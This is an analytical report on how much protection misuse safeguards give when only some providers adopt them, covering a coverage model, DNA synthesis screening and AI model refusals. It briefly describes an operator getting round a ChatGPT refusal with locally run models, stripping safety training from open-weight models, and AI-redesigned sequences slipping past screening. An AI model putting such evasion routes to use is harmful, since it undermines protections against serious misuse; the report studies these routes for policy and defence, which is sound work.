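# How much protection do safeguards give when only most providers adopt them?

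## What partial coverage means and how a safeguard can still protect

A safeguard against misuse is a check or restriction meant to stop a supplier's customers from using its product to cause serious harm. A company that makes synthetic DNA may compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences, and a company that runs an AI model may train the model to refuse certain requests. In most such markets, several firms sell similar products and usually only some of them apply a given safeguard, so a customer turned away by one firm can try another. Specialists in biosecurity, cloud computing and AI disagree about how much protection a safeguard still gives when customers can do this.

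In mid-October 2025, a user whom OpenAI links to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's first female prime minister. The plan included hostile comments on social media and complaints to Japanese politicians from invented foreign residents. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the same user returned and asked for help polishing a status report on the campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026) reports that OpenAI thinks the operators had likely run Chinese AI models on their own machines.

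AI models reach their users in two ways. A hosted model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, runs on its provider's computers, and people use it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and alter.

The campaign failed to attract an audience. Its YouTube videos drew single-digit views, and the most popular meme that OpenAI found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The refusal doesn't explain this failure, since it delayed the operators by two weeks at most. Across the operations in the same report, OpenAI judged that the popularity of the accounts mattered more than whether AI had written the posts.

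In this episode OpenAI was an adopting provider, meaning a supplier that applies the safeguard, and the source of the replacement model was in effect a non-adopting provider. Coverage is the share of supply to which the safeguard applies. Effectiveness is the chance that an adopting provider's safeguard stops a harmful request that reaches it. Displacement is the part of the blocked demand that moves to another supplier, place or method. Here the safeguard stopped the request it received, but displacement was complete.

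One episode doesn't show how often misusers move between suppliers, but the practice seems to be getting more common. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described a growing number of misusers who appeared to work with several models at once. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video generators. A refusal from one model is a small inconvenience for people who already work this way.

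### Three ways of counting coverage

"Most providers" can mean three things. Coverage by firms is the share of providers that apply the safeguard. Coverage by sales is the share of total sales made by those providers. Coverage by capability is the share of providers that apply the safeguard among those whose products are strong enough for the harmful purpose.

A safeguard's coverage can have several correct values, depending on what is counted. In a hypothetical market of ten suppliers, the two largest make 80% of sales, and only those two adopt a safeguard. Coverage is 20% by firms and 80% by sales. If only the two large firms and two small specialists make a product good enough to do the harm, coverage by capability is 50%.

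Real markets show the same spread. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *Mapping AI Policy* that most AI developers use computing infrastructure run by three companies (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud). If only those three adopted know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify who a customer is, and sometimes what the purchase is for, before a sale, coverage by sales would still be high. DNA synthesis has many small sellers, so coverage looks low when counted by firms. Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026), in *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, cite data in which about one in ten known providers has a publicly identifiable screening mechanism. Several of the leading manufacturers do screen, so coverage by sales is presumably a good deal higher.

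The best measure of coverage depends on how the misuser picks a supplier. Someone who uses a tool they already have will meet a safeguard about as often as coverage by sales suggests. For someone who picks a name from a list of sellers, coverage by firms is the better guide. A persistent misuser who shops around cares only whether at least one capable provider lacks the safeguard and is easy to find. Coverage by capability is therefore the most useful measure for determined attackers, but it is also the least stable of the three, because it can fall when an unprotected product improves, even if no firm changes its policy.

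### Denial, deterrence and monitoring

A safeguard can protect through denial, deterrence or monitoring. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, describes all three for gene synthesis. Denial means refusing a request, as when a DNA company declines to ship a fragment of smallpox. Deterrence discourages the attempt, so a would-be buyer might never place an order after learning that he must prove who he is. Monitoring leaves a record that helps to catch the person, since investigators can trace a buyer through a past order.

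People usually test denial because it is the easiest mechanism to test. A researcher sends suspicious requests to a range of suppliers and counts how many go through. That count leaves out everyone who never tried, and it treats a shipment that led to an arrest as a failure. The test also measures the mechanism that partial coverage weakens most, because a customer who has only been refused can try another supplier, unlike one who has given up or been caught by the police. Where suppliers report suspicious orders, each further attempt also raises the customer's risk of getting caught.

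IFP goes further and argues that deterrence and monitoring together protect at least as much as denial does. This is a judgement by people who work in the field at Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and it would be hard to measure for DNA. Nobody is known to have used synthetic DNA to build a bioweapon, so there is no record of attempts in which to look for a drop.

The Takaichi episode is a decent test of the distinction. The safeguard did almost nothing to deny the user AI help. But the user kept asking ChatGPT to edit status reports, which described an operation with hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and locally run Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. OpenAI matched some of the claims to real activity online, banned the account and published its findings. If the user had never used a hosted model, much of this would probably have stayed hidden.

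Still, a record protects only if somebody can act on it. Nobody was going to report this user to the local police, because the user apparently worked with them. The user wasn't much deterred either, and went back to the same company within weeks of its refusal. Curl and Rozenshtein argue that prevention becomes more valuable relative to response when the harm is hard or impossible to reverse. Monitoring suits a fraud that runs for months, but it helps against a pandemic only if investigators intervene after the purchase and before the pathogen is released.

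The developer of an open-weight model can't monitor its use, because it never sees what people do with their copies. Denial is also weaker because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), malicious users can retrain the model for harmful purposes, undo its safety training or delete the code that blocks harmful uses. Any remaining protection comes from the effort this takes.

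### The weakest link and the added obstacle

One intuition about partial coverage is that a single supplier without safeguards makes all the other suppliers' safeguards useless. Another is that each added obstacle stops some misusers, so partial coverage gives partial protection.

In economics, a "weakest-link" good is one whose amount equals the smallest contribution, $X = \min(x_1, \dots, x_I)$. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of all contributions, $X = x_1 + \dots + x_I$, though the minimum is the better rule for some goods. For example, a sea wall that each landowner builds along his own stretch of coast is only as good as its lowest stretch. Let $x_i$ be 1 for a supplier that adopts a safeguard and 0 for one that does not. If 99 of 100 suppliers adopt it, the sum is 99 but the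 minimum is 0.

Several authors apply the minimum rule, or something near it, to misuse. Zakaria and colleagues write that where actors can exploit gaps between jurisdictions, the "least stringent combination available" determines how much protection there is. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), its policy for severe risks from its most advanced models, says that Google's adoption of certain measures would effectively reduce the risk to society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes a related argument about the race between developers. It says that if one company paused to build protections while others pressed on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. This mechanism differs from misusers switching providers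 after a refusal, because it could operate even if none of them switched.

The case for the added obstacle starts from differences in how easily misusers can find substitutes. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models the choice between restricting an AI model and releasing it. The paper's premise is that restriction delays only people who lack another route to the same ability. If an actor finds substitutes at a rate of $\lambda$ per year, the chance that it still has none after $t$ years is $e^{-\lambda t}$. Commey's baseline sets $\lambda$ at 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries, so about 39% of them would still lack a substitute after one year. Opportunistic misusers may have a rate close to zero, in which case restriction keeps nearly all of them out for as long as it lasts. These rates are assumptions, not measurements. The same arithmetic can also count against restriction,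 because defenders find substitutes more slowly than sophisticated adversaries do. At the defenders' baseline rate of 0.70, about half of them would have none after a year.

A safeguard may still do some good even if it can be removed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove the protections from an open-weight model, and its concern is with highly motivated actors.

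The popular argument that flawed safeguards work well in layers supports partial adoption less than it seems to, because a misuser has to get past every layer but only one of several competing suppliers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) concluded, in its November update, that current techniques for managing AI risk are all flawed but that layering them can give much stronger protection. Biosecurity writers call this the Swiss cheese model, because every slice has holes but few holes go all the way through a stack. Two independent layers that each stop half of all attempts let a quarter through. But if one of two rival suppliers has a perfect filter and the other has none, everybody who is willing to try both gets through.

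A better reply to the weakest-link view is that partial adoption can still protect through hidden coverage, where a misuser cannot tell in advance which suppliers apply the safeguard. IFP, which calls this strategic ambiguity, argues that a DNA synthesis firm that doesn't screen is of little use to an attacker who can't identify it, because any order could lead to an investigation. But IFP also concedes that screening by a few firms gives almost no protection, and that the system fails if attackers can easily pick out the firms that don't screen. So the two sides disagree less than they seem to, at least about DNA. The hidden-coverage argument is weak for open-weight models, since anyone can test a downloaded model in private and lose nothing if it refuses.

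How much partial coverage protects also depends heavily on the kind of harm. Harm from scams or sexual deepfakes adds up person by person, so stopping the half of misusers who give up easily prevents a good part of it. When one success could kill millions, most of the danger comes from the few who do not give up, and the provider with the weakest safeguards deserves more weight.

### Why some firms adopt and others do not

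A firm that adopts a safeguard pays for it, but everyone benefits. A DNA company that checks its customers spends staff time and annoys some honest buyers, while the slightly lower chance of a pandemic benefits its competitors just as much. IFP cites a cost of about $14 for a human reviewer to check one customer, when a typical gene-length order brings in $70 to $210. Because misused DNA is hard to trace to its maker, a careless firm also has little reason to expect blame.

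Economists call this a free-rider problem, and Zakaria and colleagues describe how competition makes it worse. Firms that screen little or not at all can offer lower prices, faster delivery and less paperwork, and they can attract customers whose orders other firms might have questioned. Most of the business they gain probably comes from legitimate buyers who want to avoid paperwork. Not all non-adopters are cynical, since many operate in countries where the government has not yet addressed screening.

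Better safeguards can make the problem of partial coverage worse. Curl and Rozenshtein expect that the more effective cloud controls are at first, the stronger the incentive will become to avoid them by renting from less regulated companies or building national clouds outside American oversight.

A firm that believes overall protection is only as strong as the weakest provider's safeguards has a further reason not to adopt its own. When a rival's safeguards are lax, the firm's product has a lower marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what is already possible by other means. Google says that if other models are similarly capable and have few protections, its own release likely adds little risk. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attaches conditions, among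 them a public acknowledgement and an assessment that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. If enough firms reasoned this way without such conditions, one non-adopter could reduce coverage across a whole industry.

Anthropic has divided its policy along this line. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, the company mainly justified rewriting the policy in February 2026 by citing a collective action problem, in which the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all the leading developers do. The July version contains recommendations for the whole industry that Anthropic will not promise to follow alone, as well as measures it plans to keep whatever its rivals do, including filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. A company that believed misuse risk depended entirely on the least protected provider would have no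 reason to pay for the second group of measures to reduce misuse.

Customers sometimes give DNA providers a business reason to screen that they would otherwise lack. IFP spoke with a German DNA company that had started using a premium screening tool because its customers could qualify for American federal research grants only if their supplier screened.

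## How protection changes with coverage in a simple model

How much protection a safeguard adds when one more firm adopts it depends on how many firms have already done so and on what misusers do after a refusal. This report uses its own simple model to illustrate this. The inputs are round numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not estimates for any real market.

Suppose a misuser picks a provider at random. Let $c$ be coverage, here the chance that the chosen provider applies the safeguard, and let $e$ be effectiveness. The safeguard blocks an attempt only if the misuser lands on an adopting provider and the safeguard then works, so the chance of a block is

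$$b = c \times e$$

If coverage is 80% and safeguards stop 90% of the harmful requests they receive, the share of attempts blocked, $b$, is 0.72. The other 28% of attempts succeed because 20% reach a provider with no safeguard and 8% get past a safeguard.

After a block, the misuser stops for good with probability $s$, either because they give up or because the police catch them. Otherwise they pick a provider at random again. Let $P$ be the chance that the misuser never succeeds. This can come about in two ways. The misuser can fail once and stop, which has probability $bs$. Or they can fail once and carry on, which has probability $b(1-s)$ and puts them back where they began, with the same chance $P$ of never succeeding. So

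$$P = bs + b(1-s)P$$

and solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{bs}{1 - b(1-s)}$$

Over many misusers, $P$ is the share who never succeed, and "protection" below means this share.

With $e$ at 0.9 and $s$ at 0.5, protection is about 10% at 20% coverage, 29% at 50%, 56% at 80%, 68% at 90% and 82% at full coverage. Protection stays below 90% even at full coverage because some misusers keep trying until a safeguard fails to stop them.

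### Casual and persistent misusers

The value of $s$ matters about as much as coverage. The table keeps $e$ at 0.9 and compares casual misusers, who nearly always stop after one refusal, with persistent ones, who nearly always try again.

| Coverage | Casual ($s$ = 0.9) | In between ($s$ = 0.5) | Persistent ($s$ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| 50% | 42% | 29% | 8% |
| 80% | 70% | 56% | 20% |
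| 90% | 79% | 68% | 30% |
| 100% | 89% | 82% | 47% |

At 80% coverage, the same safeguard stops 70% of casual misusers and 20% of persistent ones. It stops nobody if $s$ is zero, meaning that the person never gives up and never gets caught. Such a person has a 28% chance of success on each try and will eventually get through, after 3.6 tries on average. The safeguard still delays them, but the formula doesn't count delay as protection.

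In a hypothetical group of 90 casual and 10 persistent misusers, again at 80% coverage, about 27 of the casual misusers and 8 of the persistent ones succeed. The safeguard stops about 65 of the 100, but persistent misusers make up 23% of those who succeed, compared with 10% of those who try. If persistent misusers also tend to be more dangerous, the number of people stopped overstates how much the safeguard reduces harm.

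The quantity $s$ is not a fixed trait of a person. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sketches how an AI developer could estimate something close to it. The paper defines a would-be misuser's "willingness to pay" as the time they would spend on an attempt. The developer hires a red team to try to get around the safeguards and records how long the team needs to get a set of harmful requests answered. Suppose a misuser can put $Q$ requests a day to an unprotected model, so that $r$ requests take $r/Q$ days. If evading the safeguards for those requests takes an extra $E(r)$ days, the misuser needs $r/Q + E(r)$ days to reach the same chance of success. A project that took 30 days might now take 50, and the safeguard would mostly stop people willing to spend 30 days but not 50.

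Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. It covers novices with less than $30,000 to spend and includes only one AI assistant, so misusers can't switch to a rival. Still, it suggests that $s$ depends on how much a refusal costs the misuser compared with what they are prepared to spend. Similarly, in Commey's model, the more an actor values access to a restricted AI model, the more effort it puts into looking for a substitute and the sooner it tends to find one. For example, someone who gives up on a prank after one refusal might well persist with a profitable fraud.

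### Why the curve bends but has no cliff

With $s$ at 0.5, raising coverage from 10% to 20% adds about 5 percentage points of protection, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds about 12. The later gain is larger because a misuser who can try again fails only if every try fails. For example, someone who gives up after three blocked tries has a $b^3$ chance of failing. Higher coverage makes each of the three blocks more likely, so the gains compound. With $e$ at 0.9, the chance of failing is 9% at 50% coverage, 37% at 80% and 53% at 90%.

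In the main model, the slope of the curve is

$$\frac{dP}{db} = \frac{s}{(1 - b(1-s))^2}$$

which climbs from $s$ when safeguards block nothing to $1/s$ when they block everything. For $s$ = 0.5 the slope goes from 0.5 to 2. For persistent misusers, with $s$ = 0.1, it goes from 0.1 to 10, so the curve stays nearly flat for a long way and then climbs steeply.

Protection rises smoothly with coverage, from about 55% at 79% coverage to about 57% at 81%. People talk of a coverage "threshold" because of the bend in the curve. Extra adoption seems to achieve little below some level, and the gains become obvious above it. The 80% target that IFP set for DNA synthesis, with the help of a similar model, is a sensible point to aim for on a smooth curve.

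The two rival intuitions about partial coverage are opposite extremes of the same formula. If every misuser stops after one refusal, $s$ is 1 and $P$ equals $b$. Protection then rises in a straight line with coverage, so each adopter adds as much as the last. If safeguards are perfect and $s$ is close to zero, protection stays near zero until coverage is almost complete, then rises steeply to 100%. This weakest-link case is the only version of the model with a truly abrupt jump, and it requires misusers who never give up or get caught, as well as safeguards that never miss.

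### Gaps that misusers can see

So far the misuser has chosen blindly. Real misusers ask around and test products, and some of them find out which providers have no safeguard. Let $v$ be the chance that a misuser can pick out a non-adopting provider beforehand. A misuser who can do this succeeds at the first try, so protection for the whole group shrinks to

$$(1 - v) \times P$$

At 80% coverage and $s$ = 0.5, raising $v$ from 0 to 0.5 cuts protection from 56% to 28%, about what 50% coverage would give if nobody could spot the gaps.

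The visibility of gaps can therefore matter more than the last points of coverage. Suppose a campaign raises coverage from 80% to 90%. If the gaps stay hidden, protection rises from 56% to 68%. But if $v$ also rises from zero to more than about 0.17, the gain disappears. $v$ could rise because a short list of holdouts is easier to remember and pass on than a long one.

Persuading the last provider to adopt safeguards can be worth a lot of effort if misusers know which provider it is. At 99% coverage, if no misusers know, closing the gap raises protection only from 80% to 82%, which hardly justifies a major effort. If half of all misusers know, closing it raises protection from 40% to 82%, because those misusers no longer have an unprotected provider to use.

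A close parallel comes from the economics of burglary. *Individual Precautions to Prevent Theft* (Shavell, 1991) compares precautions that a thief can see from the street, such as iron bars on the windows, with ones that he can't, such as a safe. Bars send the thief to a neighbour's house, but a safe doesn't because he only discovers it once he is inside. If thieves know from experience that houses tend to have safes, however, burglary pays less everywhere and they do less of it. *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, a study of hidden car trackers, starts from the same contrast between visible and hidden protection.

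In Shavell's model, householders acting alone buy fewer hidden precautions, such as safes, than would be best for them as a group, because each ignores the small deterrent effect that his own safe has on thieves in general. Visible precautions, such as bars on the windows, directly benefit the householder by driving the thief away from his house. If providers think the same way, a firm has more reason to pay for a safeguard it can advertise, which sends misusers to its competitors, than for a hidden one, which protects the whole market by leaving misusers unsure which providers have it.

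Computer security has a version of this model in which the attacker can see how well every machine is protected. *Secure or Insure?* (Grossklags, Christin and Chuang, 2008) analyzes a "weakest-target" game, in which the attacker always breaks into the least protected machine and leaves the others unharmed. Owners then compete to be slightly safer than the least safe, and for almost all parameter values they put in more effort than would be best for the group. The game describes a misuser's choice of provider quite well when $v$ is close to 1, but not who is harmed. In the game, careful owners escape harm, whereas the victims of a misused AI model or piece of DNA are mostly outsiders, who gain nothing if the misuser got the product from a careless firm instead of a careful one.

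### Where the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that tries are independent, that misusers choose providers at random and that all providers sell equally good products. None of these assumptions is exactly true in real markets. Some of the resulting errors overstate protection and others understate it.

Tries aren't independent if misusers remember who refused them. Suppose there are five providers, four of them with perfect safeguards, and a misuser never goes back to one that has refused. For $s$ = 0.5, protection is 61%, down from 67% in the original model. The drop is larger for persistent misusers, with $s$ = 0.1, from 29% to 18%, because they keep trying long enough to benefit from ruling out providers.

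Shared screening software has the opposite effect. If every adopting provider uses the same tool, and the tool either always or never refuses a given request, a misuser who is refused by one adopting provider gains nothing by trying another. This raises protection at full coverage from 82% to 90%. However, a misuser who learns to disguise a request can use the same disguise at every adopting provider.

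The chance of stopping may also rise with coverage. Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, studied what happened when British courts ordered internet companies to block access to sites with pirated films. The first block they examined, in 2012, covered only The Pirate Bay, the country's most popular piracy site. Courts ordered blocks on 19 more sites in November 2013 and another 53 a year later. None of the blocks removed any films from the internet. The researchers tracked a large panel of users and checked whether heavy users of the blocked sites changed their behaviour more than people who had used them little or not at all.

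After the Pirate Bay block, its users went to other piracy sites and to services that disguise a user's location, and they used legal sites no more than before. After each of the two larger waves, total piracy fell and the affected users increased their use of paid legal streaming by 7% to 12%. Danaher and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of switching. A user who loses one site probably knows another, but after losing nineteen may have to find an unfamiliar site, learn how it works and risk downloading malware. In the model's terms, $s$ rose with coverage, which would make the real curve bend more sharply than the one in the table.

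This is good evidence that partial coverage can work better at scale, but film pirates are an easy case. They had streaming as a cheap, legal substitute, and many were presumably casual. A person planning a serious crime has no comparable substitute.

The assumption that misusers choose providers at random fails when they can see which providers lack safeguards, but it also fails for ordinary commercial reasons. People buy from firms they know, or from the cheapest. Providers that don't adopt safeguards can charge less, which will draw some misusers even if they don't know which firms apply safeguards. The right value of $c$ is then lower than the adopters' share of firms or sales.

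The model assumes that all providers' products are equally good, so it usually underestimates protection when the adopting firms sell the best ones. Commey counts something as a substitute only if it is adequate for the specific task, and notes that one AI model could replace another for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network on its own. Suppose 80% of firms adopt safeguards, but half of the rest sell something too weak for the misuser's purpose. A misuser who picks one of these fails, as they would if refused. If this failure is as likely as a refusal to make the misuser stop, protection rises from 56% to 69%, as if coverage were 91%.

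A misuser may also have routes outside the market, such as theft or making the product at home. Commey's model accounts for these by adding up rates. If an actor has two independent routes that would each take two years on average, the expected wait for whichever comes first is one year. A safeguard that completely closes one route only doubles the expected wait, because the other route remains open.

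Finally, coverage is fixed in the formula, but real suppliers react to changes in it. Elsayyad and Konrad (2012), in *Fighting multiple tax havens*, show in a theoretical model that closing some havens reduces competition among the rest, which makes their business more profitable and makes them more reluctant to give it up. Elsayyad and Konrad conclude that closing havens one after another costs more than a single agreement covering all of them, and that the process may never finish. New suppliers can also enter. Danaher and colleagues cite earlier research showing that several new linking sites appeared after the closure of Kino.to, a popular German site with links to pirated films. If misusers are worth having as customers, or if honest customers dislike the checks enough, the last few holdouts could be the hardest to win over. Coverage might even fall again after a successful campaign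 to raise it.

### One catastrophe or many smaller harms

The formula also quantifies the difference between harms that add up and a single catastrophe. When harms add up, even modest coverage is worth having. If there are 1,000 would-be scammers with $s$ = 0.5, raising coverage from 20% to 50% stops about 190 more of them, and the people each one would have scammed are better off.

If a single success would be catastrophic, the relevant figure is the chance that nobody succeeds, which is $P^N$ for $N$ independent misusers. With one misuser, that chance is 56% at 80% coverage and 82% at full coverage. With ten, it drops to 0.3% and 13%. A 90% chance of stopping all ten would require protection of about 99%. The case for partial coverage against catastrophic misuse is therefore much stronger if capable and willing attackers are very rare. In the model, success means only that the misuser gets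 the product, and they may still fail at a later step.

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applies Hirshleifer's distinction between total effort and the weakest link to computer systems. Reliability depends on the sum of all contributions in the total-effort case and on the smallest contribution in the weakest-link case. In a third case, the best shot, only the largest contribution counts, as when a city has several walls and the highest determines whether its defense holds. The combined harm from many casual misusers is close to the total-effort case, since each adopter removes some of the harm whatever the others do. A catastrophe that one persistent attacker could cause is close to the weakest-link case.

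In Varian's total-effort case, the participant who gains most from protection relative to their costs determines its level, and everyone else free rides. In the weakest-link case, the participant who gains least relative to their costs determines it, because effort beyond that participant's level is wasted. Adding more participants with varied costs therefore makes a total-effort system more reliable and a weakest-link system less so. A determined attacker is much harder to stop in a market with hundreds of small suppliers than in one with three, even if the typical supplier is equally conscientious in both.

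Varian also finds that the two cases call for different legal rules. With total effort, it can be enough to make the party who could prevent a failure most cheaply pay for the damage. For a weakest link, such strict liability generally isn't enough, and courts need to set a standard of due care and hold liable anyone who falls short of it. This supports a legal minimum for every supplier wherever the danger comes from persistent attackers. A voluntary scheme tends to attract the firms that already gain most from safety, but in the weakest-link case protection depends on the firms that do the least.

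The best-shot case fits monitoring, because one good record may be enough to expose a whole operation. At 80% coverage, 72% of the misusers who never give up will meet at least one refusal before they succeed. Under the formula, protection against these people is zero if none of them is ever caught. But each refusal is also a chance to report them, and a single report that leads to an arrest is enough to stop that person, however many other suppliers would have sold to them without asking. Grossklags and colleagues give an example in which the same logic helps the other side, because information stays available to the public as long as one computer on a network still serves it.

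## Screening of synthetic DNA orders

Synthetic DNA is a good first case for the model because specialists have estimated both how many suppliers screen their orders and how well the screening works. By one count most of the market screens orders, but by another hardly any does. The best-known test suggests that screening misses much of what it should catch.

### What providers sell and what they check

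Researchers usually order DNA online. They send the sequence as a string of letters, and the provider makes the molecule and ships it. Products range from short single strands, called oligonucleotides (oligos), to whole genes. Laboratories use them to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and gene therapies.

The same service can supply parts of a virus. Many viral genomes are short, and anyone can read them online. The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 has about 30,000 letters, compared with 3 billion for the human genome. Microbiologists built the poliovirus genome from scratch in 2002 for $300,000, and IFP puts the price of the same material today at less than $1,000. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (Berman, 2026) reports that scientists have since made the 1918 influenza virus and horsepox from synthetic DNA.

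Sentinel Bio and its research partners compared more than 200 points, from pipettes to safety cabinets, where someone could try to stop a biological weapon from being made. They judged synthetic DNA the most promising, partly because a DNA seller, unlike a pipette seller, learns what the customer wants to make.

Sequence screening compares each order with a database of DNA from dangerous pathogens and toxins. Customer screening is a know-your-customer check on the buyer. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 organizations in the industry and reconstructed the usual procedure. The provider confirms the customer's identity and their link to an institution that has a legitimate use for DNA. If the ordered sequence most closely matches a dangerous one, an employee reviews the order. The employee may ask for an export licence, or for evidence of a real project with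 suitable safety precautions, and then approves or cancels the sale.

Both checks can miss a dangerous order. Governments drew up the official lists for known pathogens, so a new sequence with a dangerous function may not be on them. Berman points out that a malicious buyer may work at a respectable institution or pose as a qualified researcher.

Companies began screening orders before any government asked them to. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the poliovirus work of 2002, after which private organizations took the first steps against misuse. By the mid-2000s, some of these organizations had written screening software for companies to use voluntarily. In 2006, a journalist from *The Guardian* had a fragment of smallpox DNA sent to a private address. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium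 (IGSC), whose members agree to follow a common screening protocol, was formed in 2009. The American government issued non-binding guidance in 2010.

Most of the established IGSC members Kane and Parker interviewed said that screening had a noticeable cost, mainly in staff time. Many of them thought this cost was reasonable compared with the consequences of producing a dangerous sequence. A large, well-known firm has more to lose from such a mistake than a small one, which may be why the free-rider problem hasn't kept the leading companies out of the consortium.

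The common protocol left a lot of room for variation, and Kane and Parker report that no two companies seemed to screen in exactly the same way. Only seven evaluated their own procedures regularly or at random, for example by testing them with known dangerous sequences. Very few had a defined procedure for reporting a suspicious order to the police, and some didn't know how they would do it. Kane and Parker call this perhaps the most pressing weakness they found. Refusing an order without reporting it adds little to monitoring or deterrence. The sample probably also makes the industry look better than it is. Kane and Parker approached 56 organizations, and 14 of the 18 that took part were IGSC members.

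### Why coverage is both 80% and 10%

The IGSC has long estimated that its members account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a Geneva organization that promotes screening, maps DNA providers worldwide. Zakaria and colleagues take their one-in-ten figure from this map, on which only 69 of more than 700 known providers have publicly identifiable screening.

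Both figures can be right because the first roughly measures coverage by sales and the second measures coverage by firms. If the 69 firms made 80% of all sales, their average sales would be about 37 times those of the remaining firms. That is quite plausible, since Kane and Parker's respondents ranged from laboratories with fewer than ten people to multinationals with billions of dollars in revenue.

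The two figures also cover somewhat different markets. The IGSC's estimate is for gene synthesis, and IFP counts only about 200 providers of gene-length DNA worldwide and up to five times as many makers of oligos. If all 69 firms sold gene-length DNA, they would be about a third of those providers rather than a tenth.

The 10% is a lower bound because some providers may screen orders without saying so on their websites, and IBBIS can't count them. Still, much of the apparent gap in screening is probably real. In interviews that IBBIS arranged across 15 African countries, researchers described little or no screening by the providers they used.

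The 80% figure is the industry's own estimate of the market share held by firms that have promised to screen. It doesn't measure how many dangerous orders those firms would stop.

### The test with influenza fragments

In October 2023, Edison, Toner and Esvelt tried to buy fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused the deadliest pandemic of the twentieth century, from 38 providers. According to Zakaria and colleagues, 36 of the providers shipped fragments, including 12 of the 13 IGSC members. Together, the fragments were enough to reconstruct the genome. The customer had no laboratory, so careful customer screening could have stopped the orders even where sequence screening did not.

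Membership of the consortium made almost no difference. Outside it, 24 of 25 providers shipped.

IFP says that specialists "hotly debated" the method. One difficulty is deciding what counts as a failure, since the fragments were not legally controlled and a provider could appear among the 36 without breaking any rule. Edison, Toner and Esvelt used their result to argue that the government should regulate the fragments. The test also covered only one virus, and experts placed the orders, so a less skilled buyer might have been refused more often.

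Other evidence supports the result. The IFP report draws on three unpublished studies, one that its authors helped with and two more, from 2023 and 2024, that they reviewed. It says these confirm the general finding that screening was too weak to stop determined buyers. The researchers kept the studies private to avoid advertising specific weaknesses, which is sensible but means that outsiders can't check them. The report also describes how its authors had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office without being asked any questions.

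The table shows the protection the formula gives for these figures when $s$, the chance that a misuser stops after a refusal, is 0.5. The first row uses IFP's 2030 targets, which call for more than 80% of companies to screen and 90% of providers to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests.

| Coverage | Effectiveness | Where the figures come from | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 90% | Targets for 2030 | 56% |
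| 10% | 90% | Count of firms on the IBBIS map, with good screening | 5% |
| 80% | 1 in 13 | IGSC share of capacity, with screening as in the test | 3% |
| 100% | 1 in 13 | Every provider screens, but only as well as in the test | 4% |

Poor screening by most providers protects about as little as good screening by a tenth of them. If the test is representative, persuading the remaining providers to screen the same way would raise protection by one percentage point.

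IFP's report argues that getting more providers to screen should come before technical work on better screening, because a misuser doesn't need to fool a screening system while so many providers have none. That's right for someone who picks a name from a long list of sellers. But a person who goes to a large, well-known company will usually meet a safeguard already, so its quality matters more than how many other providers screen.

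The effectiveness figure of 1 in 13 is very uncertain. Even if the 13 members were a random sample of the consortium, one refusal would be consistent with a true refusal rate anywhere from nearly zero to about 36%. Protection would be 17% at the top of that range with 80% coverage. The figure also applies to only one kind of order. Screening that fails against an expert may still catch a person who simply asks for a listed sequence.

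Someone who obtains the DNA for misuse still needs skill and equipment to turn it into a working virus. In a trial partly funded by Sentinel Bio, 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models from mid-2025. The models gave no substantial help with the full set of tasks needed to build a virus, though the group with access did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. The IFP authors expect later models to help more.

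In late October 2023, after the test, the American health department published new guidance that asks providers to screen sequences as short as 50 letters within three years. The IGSC protocol of the time started at 200. The first internationally negotiated standard for screening appeared in 2024. The Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, a group of companies and scientists, has since sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, which gives providers a shared definition of what is dangerous. Customer checks have also become much cheaper. IFP cites a study in which AI assistance cut the cost of a check from $14 when done manually to $1.18 and was at least as accurate.

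Attackers' tools have improved too. IFP describes a study in *Science* which found that AI protein design tools from around 2023 could rewrite dangerous sequences so that screening software missed them. When researchers made a few harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way, the proteins didn't reliably keep their function. Developers have since patched the screening software, but later tests cited by Zakaria and colleagues found that performance still varied between screening tools.

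Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) report in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that new ways of assembling genomes from oligos have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own, and that many current screening protocols may be inadequate against AI agents without further patches. This is a notable concession, because all three work at Sentinel Bio and have argued for screening for years. The effectiveness of screening today could be well above 1 in 13 for an ordinary request and no better than that for a sophisticated one.

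### The model behind the 80% target

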